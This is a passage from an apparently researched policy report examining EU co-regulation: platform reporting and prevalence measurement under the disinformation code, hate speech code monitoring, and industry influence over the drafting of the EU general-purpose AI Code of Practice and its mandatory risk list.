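*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the first reports under the 2022 code, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. The reports ran to 859 pages. For each measure, coders recorded whether the description and the figures were each complete, then gave a score of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Two people coded each section independently, and the lead authors settled disagreements.

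Google scored 2.1 on average, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. Excluding Twitter, 49% of the measures that called for a description had an incomplete one, and 58% of those that called for figures had incomplete figures. TikTok had the lowest share of measures with incomplete figures (50%) and Meta the highest (65%). Figures counted as incomplete if any requested number was missing, including a breakdown by country, or if the method behind them was unsuitable, so the 58% is not the share of requested numbers that the platforms left out.

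The results by topic, with Twitter included, differ much more than the results by company:

| Topic | Measures with incomplete descriptions | Measures with incomplete figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising | 56% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Advertising placement | 58% | 64% | 1.9 |
| Manipulation, such as fake accounts | 56% | 94% | 1.9 |
| Tools for users | 37% | 52% | 1.9 |
| Support for fact-checkers | 63% | 72% | 1.7 |
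| Support for researchers | 83% | 89% | 1.6 |

The good result for political advertising is partly misleading because there were few platforms to assess. Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of that section, saying they ban political ads. The two sections that require platforms to give outsiders data, money or access scored lowest.

Missing country figures and weak methods both contributed to the 94% on manipulation. Microsoft gave data on four of the twelve manipulation techniques in the reporting template. It measured fake followers on LinkedIn by counting the fake accounts that had followed somebody, although one fake account can follow hundreds of people. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, which Mündges and Park call implausibly low. Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms.

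The platforms' descriptions could be just as unhelpful. When asked about tools that improve media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Google reported its payments to fact-checking funds without separating the EU from the rest of the world.

In fairness, these were the platforms' first reports, and according to the code, the first round might need improvement. The scores also depend on the coders' judgement, and they measure how fully a firm reported, not how much it did about disinformation.

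Later assessments suggest that the gaps were more than early problems. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), a study by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the reports for January to June 2024. Citing the study, Euronews reported that the big platforms weren't doing enough. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers from 21 EU countries. She rated every company's cooperation with fact-checkers as partial, except Microsoft's, which she rated low. Only TikTok scored above low on giving fact-checkers access to data.

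The survey covered 50 agreements between fact-checkers and platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. Fact-checkers rated their experience with Meta as good or fair and with TikTok as poor, though the TikTok rating rests on four agreements. They also have a financial interest in these partnerships. Their most common complaint is that they rarely learn whether a fact-check led to a label or made a post less visible. This is harder to discount than the ratings because it concerns a fact. The Commission had asked for this information in its Guidance, along with views and shares before and after each fact-check. In the code, this became information "such as (depending on the service)" clicks or actions taken.

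### Signing again in 2025

Under Elon Musk, Twitter barely took part in the code before leaving it in May 2023. Its only report under the 2022 version got the lowest possible score on every measure. Many sections were empty, and others were apparently copied from its website. Later that year the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company under the DSA, partly over its measures against manipulation.

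The other large platforms stayed but dropped individual measures. The code's preamble allows a signatory to unsubscribe from measures that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable" if it gives reasons. It also let signatories revise their choices just before the code came under the DSA. They submitted new lists in January 2025, and on 13 February the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code's conversion under the DSA, with its wording hardly changed.

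Democracy Reporting International (2025), a group that signed the code itself, counted the measures that each service had accepted in 2022 and in 2025. Added up by company, its figures are:

| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 103 | −54% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 226 | 155 | −31% |
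| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 11 | 855 | 583 | −32% |

In these totals, every measure has equal weight and is counted once for each service that accepted it. Some of the cuts may matter little, because the DSA now requires very large platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements and to give vetted researchers access to data. A platform that drops a measure overlapping with these requirements is still legally bound by them.

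Fact-checking is different because no specific DSA rule requires it. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reported in January 2025 that several of the companies were reducing their commitments considerably. Google had told the Commission the same month that it would not build fact-checks into Search or YouTube, arguing that doing so was neither appropriate nor effective for its services. Meta kept its fact-checking measures in the EU, even though Mark Zuckerberg had just announced the end of the programme in the United States. Democracy Reporting International noted a hint that this could change, and in its report for late 2025 Meta was still reviewing its practices in light of Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections.

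Cost may explain what platforms agreed to. The fact-checking chapter is among the expensive ones. A platform that accepts all of it has to pay outside organisations fairly, reach agreements covering every member state, use the results in every language and build tools that show fact-checkers what happened to their work. SLI 2.1.1 requires only a count that an advertising system produces more or less automatically. Meta's decision also fits this explanation. Meta already had partnerships with 29 organisations in 23 languages, according to Botan, so promising to continue added less to its costs than starting from scratch would have added to a competitor's.

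Cost doesn't explain everything, though. In its report, Meta now marks Measures 1.1 and 1.2 as not applicable. These measures require platforms to have policies that stop purveyors of disinformation from earning advertising money, and to report how often they enforce them. Yet in the same report Meta refers to its Content Monetization Policy, which prohibits making money from misinformation. If that policy is still in place, dropping the measures saves Meta only the reporting and the obligation to an auditor. Meta therefore seems to object more to legal exposure than to the expense of having a policy, although compiling enforcement figures for thirty countries also costs money.

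The timing supports the same conclusion. Until July 2025, a platform that signed a measure and then neglected it risked little more than bad publicity. The European Commission confirms that the DSA's yearly audits have covered the code since then. With audits approaching, firms cut the number of measures they accepted from 855 to 583.

The European Commission defends the conversion on the grounds that "full adherence" can count in platforms' favour under the DSA, which gives them a reason to sign up to more commitments. When it endorsed the code, it also urged platforms to fill the gaps in their reporting and discuss their reduced commitments with the code's task-force. In *A step towards a safer information space in Europe* (2025), the fact-checkers' own network, EFCSN, similarly welcomed the conversion but regretted the withdrawals. Mündges told Tech Policy Press, in *The EU's Code of Practice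 on Disinformation*, that if Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes in Europe, it would have to show that the notes work.

The value of the audits depends on the benchmarks the auditors use. The code's indicators have no targets, and Interface found in November 2025 that no standard method for auditing these codes existed. The preamble of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation instead calls for each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. It states that these benchmarks can be expected to differ between signatories because their services differ. The signatories had given the same reason in 2020 for keeping their KPIs loose.

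## Why did the codes not measure how much disinformation and hate speech was spreading?

The Commission wanted the 2022 disinformation code to include structural indicators, which would show whether the platforms' actions reduced disinformation. The signatories only promised in the code to develop them. Under Commitment 41, they would publish a first set of indicators and a first measurement within nine months of signing, by March 2023. The other signatories would do the measuring with data from the platforms.

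### From six areas to two

The signatories set up a working group in June 2022, and the Commission asked EDMO for a proposal to start the discussion. EDMO delivered it in September. Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, describe its six areas:

- **Prevalence:** the share of disinformation in a random sample of public posts from each country, weighted by how many people viewed them.
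- **Sources:** the number of accounts that spread disinformation, their reach and the size of their networks.
- **Audience:** anonymised characteristics of the people who saw disinformation or reacted to it, compared with the audience of popular news brands.
- **Demonetisation:** the revenue, in euros, that disinformation earned.
- **Fact-checking:** what platforms spent on it and what effect it had.
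- **Investment in the code:** the money and staff that signatories devoted to it.

*Structural indicators to assess effectiveness of the EU's Code of Practice* (Nenadic, Brogi and Bleyer-Simon, 2023) calls this first proposal a "minimum and first step". The working group and EDMO soon agreed to begin with only prevalence, sources and audience, because the proposal was broad and time was short. Several platforms offered data in the autumn, but the datasets didn't allow a satisfactory comparison between services. The platforms replied that they had done all they could within legal and other constraints.

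In January 2023 they agreed to consider hiring an outsider, and the working group chose TrustLab, a company whose founders had worked at Google, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. According to CMPF, the research centre that leads EDMO's work on the indicators, the code's working groups judged TrustLab's bid the most complete, given the limits on time, funding and access to data. The audience indicator was dropped at this stage. EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of Structural Indicators published* attributes the narrow scope to a very short timeframe and the limited resources negotiated with the platforms, which were paying for the study.

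| EDMO's area | First set agreed in 2022 | TrustLab, 2023 and 2024 | Science Feedback, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Yes | Only in search results | Yes, on five topics |
| Sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audience | Yes | No | No |
| Demonetisation | No | No | In part |
| Fact-checking | No | No | No |
| Investment in the code | No | No | No |

### What TrustLab found

The pilot came out on 26 September 2023, six months late, as the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023). It covered Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Without access to the platforms' internal data, TrustLab could not draw a random sample, so it used their search boxes:

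1. Analysts in each country collected about 100 current false claims from fact-checkers and similar sources, and later added 30 more in each of two further rounds.
2. In every round they drew 40 of these claims and turned them into search terms.
3. They typed the terms into each platform from newly created accounts and kept up to five posts per search.
4. Reviewers judged whether each post was dubious, whether its claims could be checked and whether it could do harm.

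This produced 6,155 different posts over six weeks. TrustLab's main measure was "discoverability", the percentage of search results that contained misinformation or disinformation. It was highest on Twitter, at 43%, and lowest on YouTube, at 8%.

Discoverability is useful for assessing a search engine, but it doesn't measure prevalence. A platform could improve its score by hiding false posts from search results while still recommending them in its feed. TrustLab defended the approach by citing a Stanford study which found that people who watch extremist videos on YouTube have mostly gone looking for them. TrustLab also acknowledged that small samples made some estimates imprecise. On TikTok, for example, the average false post got about 5% as many reactions, comments and shares as the average other post, but a few very popular Slovak posts probably explain most of that gap.

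On the day the pilot's results were published, the Commission announced that X (formerly Twitter) had the largest ratio of disinformation posts, according to EUbusiness' *Twitter has largest ratio of disinformation posts, says EU* (2023). X had left the code four months earlier. At a later public meeting, in November 2023, stakeholders were largely positive about the pilot as a first attempt, though several researchers asked for access to the underlying data.

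The working group planned to measure twice a year, but the second study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), appeared a year after the first. TrustLab added France, tripled the number of posts and recorded whether platforms had labelled them. The study still covered only two indicators, and it no longer included X. Of the 18,385 posts, 22% contained misinformation, and 95% of those had no visible label or fact-check. The 95% figure is a poor measure of how much the platforms did overall, because a search could not find posts they had removed, and TrustLab didn't check whether labels appeared later. But a platform's own count of labels can't show what share of misinformation is unlabelled.

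### Measurement moves outside the code

The next two rounds came from a consortium of fact-checkers and researchers led by the organisation Science Feedback. The European Media and Information Fund, which had called for tests of the structural indicators in January 2024, paid for the work. The consortium collected millions of posts on Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Half of its search terms were neutral, such as "migrants". It then drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving a post with a million views a hundred times the chance of one with 10,000, and fact-checkers labelled them. The formula for prevalence was

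*P = F / (F + C + U) × 100*

where *F* is the number of false or misleading posts that may cause public harm, *C* the number of credible ones and *U* the number that nobody can verify, such as opinions.

| Platform | TrustLab, 2023 | TrustLab, 2024 | Science Feedback, spring 2025 | Science Feedback, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 31% | 44% | 13% | 15% |
| Instagram | 24% | Second highest | 8% | 8% |
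| LinkedIn | 9% | Second lowest | 2% | 1% |
| TikTok | 20% | Third highest | 20% | 25% |
| X (Twitter) | 43% | Not included | 11% | 11% |
| YouTube | 8% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

The two TrustLab columns give shares of search results, while the other two estimate the share of what people viewed on the five topics, so the fall from 43% to 11% on X does not show an improvement. The ranking of the platforms also depends on the method, as TikTok looks average in the first column and worst in the last.

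Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) comes much closer to EDMO's original idea than TrustLab did. It doesn't show what share of all posts on a platform is false, because it leaves out entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found broadly similar results six months later, which gives more confidence in the method. The rise it found on TikTok may be real, but the published margins of error don't account for the choice of search terms.

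The two projects measured engagement differently, and their results seem to conflict. In 2024 TrustLab found that posts by disinformation actors received less engagement than other posts on every platform. Science Feedback found that on nearly all platforms unreliable accounts got more engagement per post than credible accounts with a comparable following, about ten times as much on X. Both can be true, because credible accounts have far more followers and Science Feedback divides by the number of followers. A working group's choice of formula would therefore affect how alarming the published result looked.

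By 2026, outsiders had shown that a version of the main indicator could be measured. The code had no target for it, and good measurements over time wouldn't be enough to tell whether the code works. X left the code in 2023, yet in October 2025 it had a lower prevalence than TikTok and Facebook, which stayed. To isolate the code's effect, researchers would need figures from before 2022 or a convincing comparison group.

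### Four explanations

*Disputed definitions* made measurement difficult. The code's definition of disinformation depends partly on intent, which isn't visible in a post. TrustLab inferred intent from signs such as misleading headlines and repeated activity, and it changed its test for a "disinformation actor" between its two studies. In 2023, an account normally needed three misleading posts and either 5,000 followers or frequent posts about one topic. In 2024, the warning signs included having fewer than 100 followers. Science Feedback counted false claims regardless of intent. When it also included abusive posts and posts that support a false narrative without stating a falsehood, TikTok's figure rose from 25% to 43%.

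A regulator writing the code alone would have had the same trouble, and perhaps more, because many people would object to a public authority deciding which political claims are false. But both projects published figures despite the disagreements.

Cost would also have remained a problem without joint drafting. TrustLab proposed studying what platforms recommend in their feeds, but the budget was too small. EDMO was an obvious candidate to take over the measurement, but it is a collection of separately funded projects and lacked the resources. Joint drafting changed who decided how much to spend, because the companies under study negotiated the budget. Nenadić and colleagues see an inherent conflict of interest when signatories evaluate their own code. They recommend a research project with several years of secure funding, which could come from an EU pilot project, regular contributions by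 signatories or fines under the DSA.

*Lack of data* is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Each measurement had to work around missing data, and TrustLab dropped two of EDMO's measures of sources because of it. In December 2024 Science Feedback invoked Article 40(12), the DSA's rule on researchers' access to publicly available data, and asked six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube eventually opened a technical interface for collecting posts. No platform cooperated on data that isn't public, including records of who earns money from advertising.

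LinkedIn's sample suggests that the request was technically feasible. A regulator acting alone could have required such samples from the start, whereas the working group had to accept what the platforms offered. Experience with Article 40(12) suggests that even a legal duty needs enforcement before it produces data.

*Reluctance to be compared* is harder to establish, because a company that fears a bad ranking can cite privacy law or a lack of time instead. LinkedIn, the only platform that handed over the full sample, also had the lowest prevalence, which is consistent with such reluctance. But TikTok, which had the highest, did give access to its interface, and four companies had paid for a study that ranked them by name. The platforms seem most reluctant where money is involved. Even there, an innocent explanation is possible, because EDMO itself left demonetisation out of its minimum set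 in 2024, saying that it raised too many open questions, although it called the subject a priority. Science Feedback later partly measured monetisation from outside and found that 81% of eligible unreliable YouTube channels appeared to earn money, compared with 90% of credible ones. It could not measure this for four of the six platforms.

Even if the regulator had written the code alone, it would still have been hard to define what to count, and most of the cost of measuring it would have remained. The firms had more influence over the data and the budget, which they controlled, and over the timing. The 2022 text immediately included the figures that platforms could report about themselves, but left those that might have embarrassed them to a working group.

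### The two numbers in the hate speech code

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the hate speech code with the Commission in May 2016. It is three pages long and has 12 commitments, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025). The main commitment is to review the majority of notices about hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts that qualify.

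The Commission organised a test of this promise. Organisations across the EU reported posts that they considered illegal hate speech and recorded how each company responded. They needed no internal data, and they could refer to criminal law for a definition, although its application to a particular post is often debatable. The test produced two main figures, the share of notices reviewed within 24 hours and the share of reported posts that the company removed. European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists seven rounds, and the factsheets and reports published after them give these averages:

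| Round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| December 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| December 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Unlike the service-level indicators in the disinformation code, the review figure has a target, and outsiders do the counting. The companies missed the target in 2016 and have met it on average since. They clearly became better at handling these notices, which matters to anyone who reports a threat and wants an answer.

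The removal rate doesn't show how much hate speech is left on a platform, because it is a share of the posts that monitors reported. Suppose monitors report 100 posts in each of two years, and the platform removes 28 in the first year and 70 in the second. The removal rate rises from 28% to 70%, but if the number of illegal posts on the platform doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 over the same period, users still see far more hate speech. The removal rate fell after 2020, which may mean that platforms became more lenient or that monitors reported more borderline cases, for which a lower rate could be correct.

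Firms may also behave differently during a test. EUbusiness reports that an EU-funded project repeated the fifth round at another time, using a very similar method, and found that some companies removed slightly to significantly less. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* describes a separate test in which about 19% of the antisemitic posts that users flagged disappeared, compared with 18% of those that nobody flagged. Without a comparison group like this, a removal rate shows little about the effect of flagging.

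Surveys can measure exposure more directly. One in three people over 15 in the EU has come across content on social networks that they considered harmful, according to ABC Color's *La UE critica la resistencia de las plataformas* (2026). That category is much wider than illegal hate speech, but repeating a survey with the same questions could show whether people are encountering more or less harmful content.

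The firms' interests do not fully explain the choice of numbers. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) also gives removal rates, feedback rates and assessment times, and the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) is a group of campaigning organisations with no interest in flattering platforms. Outsiders can collect these figures on a modest budget.

### What changed in 2025

Twelve services signed the revised hate speech code of January 2025, and seven of them are large enough to need a yearly independent audit under the DSA. The code's central measure was still the share of notices reviewed within 24 hours. Euronews (2025) reported a commitment to review at least two-thirds in that time, which would have been slightly above the 2022 average, but the Commission described the commitment as at least 50% when it published the first results in April 2026. The code also provides for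 transparency about what platforms do to reduce the prevalence of hate speech, as Lacourt notes, but describing those efforts doesn't measure how prevalent hate speech is.

The new test resembles mystery shopping and lasts six weeks at most. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that in the first test, in November and December 2025, only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. They reviewed most of the notices within 24 hours. All except X disputed a significant share of them or classed them as errors, often apparently because the monitors had used the wrong reporting channel.

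Electron Libre puts the removal rate at 60.6% and calls this a slight decline from 2022. The Commission warns that the method has changed too much to compare the 2025 results with earlier rounds.

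## How much say did the firms have in the EU's AI code?

The platforms wrote most of the disinformation code themselves, so they could put their preferences into it directly. For the AI code, the Commission had independent experts do the drafting, and the providers had to influence the text through those experts or through the Commission. There is plenty of evidence on how they tried, but much less on how far they succeeded.

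### Ten months of drafting

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out who could take part. Providers qualified if they offered models in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations had to have a presence in the EU and represent people the code would affect. Academics could join as individuals from anywhere.

The opening meeting took place online on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants. They could choose among four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical measures to reduce that risk, and governance inside the companies. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who ran these groups included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

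After each draft, participants could comment at a working-group meeting or in writing, and the chairs then wrote the next version. The chairs' opening statement to the third draft gives the number of written submissions up to that point:

| Stage | Date | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | Closed in September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 |
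| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Due by 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None |

The final text came ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. More than three months passed between the last date for comments and publication, with no further public draft. Outsiders can compare the third draft with the final text, but they can't see when or why it changed in between.

The AI Office required the chairs to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They had to declare any interests related to the code, and they worked unpaid. These rules strictly limit financial conflicts but do less about other pressures on a drafter, such as depending on the companies' technical knowledge or wanting them to sign. Under the call, the working group on risk assessment also had to build its list of risks on a proposal from the AI Office.

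### Who could talk to the chairs

Providers had a channel that nobody else had, because the AI Office invited them to workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to the general meetings. The European Commission justified this in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) on the grounds that the code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, that draft drew on both the workshop and the public consultation.

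In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of this process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code. Its claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
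| Only providers could attend the workshops | The AI Office's own announcements |
| Fifteen US companies were on the invitation list, nearly half the total | A reported list of invitees |
| Other participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments in meetings | A named participant from Article 19, a rights organisation |
| Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft | The same participant; the Commission announced the plan |
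| Other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops | Unnamed sources |
| Organisers sometimes avoided controversial questions | Unnamed sources |
| The consultants who supported the drafting had ties to providers | Public statements, including the consultants' own |
| Google and Microsoft lobbied against the same provisions | Confidential papers that the two groups saw |

The unequal access is beyond serious dispute. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". His account is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which included plans for the provider workshops from the start. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offers a better defence in the investigation, suggesting that the arrangement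 could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

The other participants mostly listened at the meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. A representative of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the council publicly complained that the procedure was flawed and favoured the AI industry. The council had an interest in the outcome, since its members want stricter copyright rules.

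The workshop for civil society came late in the drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced the last drafting round in March 2025. The chairs were still planning to invite civil society and companies that build on others' models to extra workshops, but by then they had met the providers in several rounds. The participant from Article 19 recalls hearing at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

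The claim that participants never received minutes may be the most serious, but it comes from unnamed sources and its support is weaker. The AI Office had promised all participants high-level minutes. It also let the workshops run under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. If the sources are right, a campaign group would not have known about a technical objection that a provider had raised, and so could not have answered it.

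Google, however, complained at a meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the providers on the list, just over thirty of the nearly 400 approved organisations were providers. But the chairs didn't decide the text by vote. When a few people write the text, talking to them directly probably gives a company more influence than having many allies in an online meeting.

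### The consultants

The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone helps French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while the drafting was under way. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of several providers. Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying corporate members of CEPS.

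Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that in June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. But Christoph Demmke, a public management expert whom the groups consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic.

How much say the firms had depends a good deal on what the consultants did. Unnamed insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised the written comments. This is plausible, because the AI Office's call had listed "consolidating inputs" among the contractor's likely tasks. Someone who condenses 336 submissions can make an argument look common or marginal without changing the code's text, but nobody has produced a summary that did this.

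### Threatening not to sign

In its call, the AI Office planned a closing meeting where providers could say whether they expected to use the code. The companies made their intentions known before that meeting.

In early January 2025, eight industry associations told the Commission that the code would add requirements the AI Act did not contain (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). On 4 February, five months before the final text existed, Meta's Joel Kaplan came out against signing and called the code "unworkable and infeasible". Google's Kent Walker called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" the same month, DIGIT reported, but he left open whether Google would sign.

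Google may have had more leverage than Meta for that reason. A company's threat not to sign gives the drafters a reason to make concessions only if those concessions might change its mind. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, cite Meta's announcement as a sign that its decision had little to do with the code's content. They also argue that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which invited those companies to bargain.

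The US government also put pressure on the EU. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice-President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to taxes and fines on American technology firms. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about the code. Kroet reports that the Commission confirmed to journalists that it had received the letter. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and also pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Chief executives of leading European firms asked for relief too, calling in early July for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

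The Commission's public position was already moving closer to the companies'. At the Paris summit, a week after Meta and Google criticised the draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission had its own reasons for making competitiveness a priority, so it's difficult to separate its influence from the companies'.

The most serious allegation concerns the last weeks of drafting. On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a small number of leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Paul Nemitz had retired from the Commission that year after serving as a director there, so he may well have known people involved. But the allegation remains unproven, because the article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the companies or quote a witness.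 Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all said after publication that they still had to study the text. Their statements don't refute the allegation, since they might have seen an earlier version, and a company that had received a privileged copy would have little reason to say so.

### Did the drafts go beyond the law?

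The companies' main argument was legal. A code can spell out the duties in the AI Act, but it can't create new ones. The Act is so vague, however, that the same requirement can look like a detail of an existing duty or a new duty. For example, the Act requires adversarial testing without saying who must do it. A provider could reasonably regard a rule that outsiders must take part as a new duty, while a drafter could regard it as part of what "state of the art" means.

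Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes a description of the final code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". Meta's Kaplan disagrees, saying in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) that the code contains measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

The drafting stage mattered more because the Commission says it could not change individual passages afterwards. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code exempts providers from some of the Act's requirements on energy data. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked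 the Commission to clarify that position. If the Commission is right, in July 2025 it could only accept the whole text or reject ten months of work a few weeks before the rules took effect.

### Who signed

Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. A copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from September 2026 gives this picture:

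- **Whole code (21):** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, along with Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.
- **Safety and Security chapter only:** xAI, which must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.
- **Refused:** Meta.

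An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names. Eight of them, all little-known firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and one firm has been added. Apple and Hugging Face were reportedly invited to the provider workshops but are not listed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed either.

Signing had practical benefits beyond friendlier supervision. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines. Signatories also keep a formal channel to the regulator through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Bertuzzi also writes that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

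xAI's choice is interesting because the chapter it accepted is the one on systemic risk. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company acknowledged that part of the code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". An unnamed source at an AI governance non-profit had told Corporate Europe Observatory much the same about the drafting. Companies resisted external evaluation and some measures to reduce risk, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. One company and one anonymous source are not much to go on. Still, they suggest that the firms' hardest bargaining was over something other than catastrophic risk.

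### From access to influence

On copyright, the second draft required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected in their lobby papers that such measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Writers and publishers were pushing for stricter rules, so the chairs were not simply following a consensus.

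This is better evidence than a count of meetings, because it connects a specific request to a later change. The third draft also made discrimination an optional risk, as the same companies had requested. But the chairs may have decided that the companies were right about the law, or the Commission may have wanted a lighter code anyway. Other participants may also have made the same requests in their written comments. The identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers on discrimination suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied a common source, but it doesn't explain why the chairs agreed.

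When Google announced that it would sign, it said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than the code did at the start. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. These statements support the view that the text moved towards what the companies wanted, but they don't establish that the companies caused the change. A company that has just decided to sign also has a reason to call the result an improvement.

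Academic work hasn't settled how much say the firms had. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, describe large technology companies as co-producers of EU regulation. They compare the final code with the AI Act and ethics guidelines from 2019, and find that the code turns ethical questions into documentation and technical procedure. But they don't include the code's earlier drafts in the comparison. A code written by engineers and lawyers without company involvement might also have relied heavily on documents, for the reasons that Coglianese and Lazer give.

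The workshop minutes and written submissions would help most in judging how much influence the companies had, ideally alongside the chairs' reasons for each major change. Without these records, a deletion that a company requested is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. If a burdensome obligation stayed in the code despite the companies' objections, that is evidence that their influence was limited.

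## Which risks stayed on the AI code's mandatory list?

A provider that signs the AI code must assess certain risks whatever its model is like. The chairs published four versions of this mandatory list between November 2024 and July 2025. Attacks with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation were on all four. Large-scale discrimination was on two, but the chairs removed it in March 2025, after Google and Microsoft lobbied for the change.

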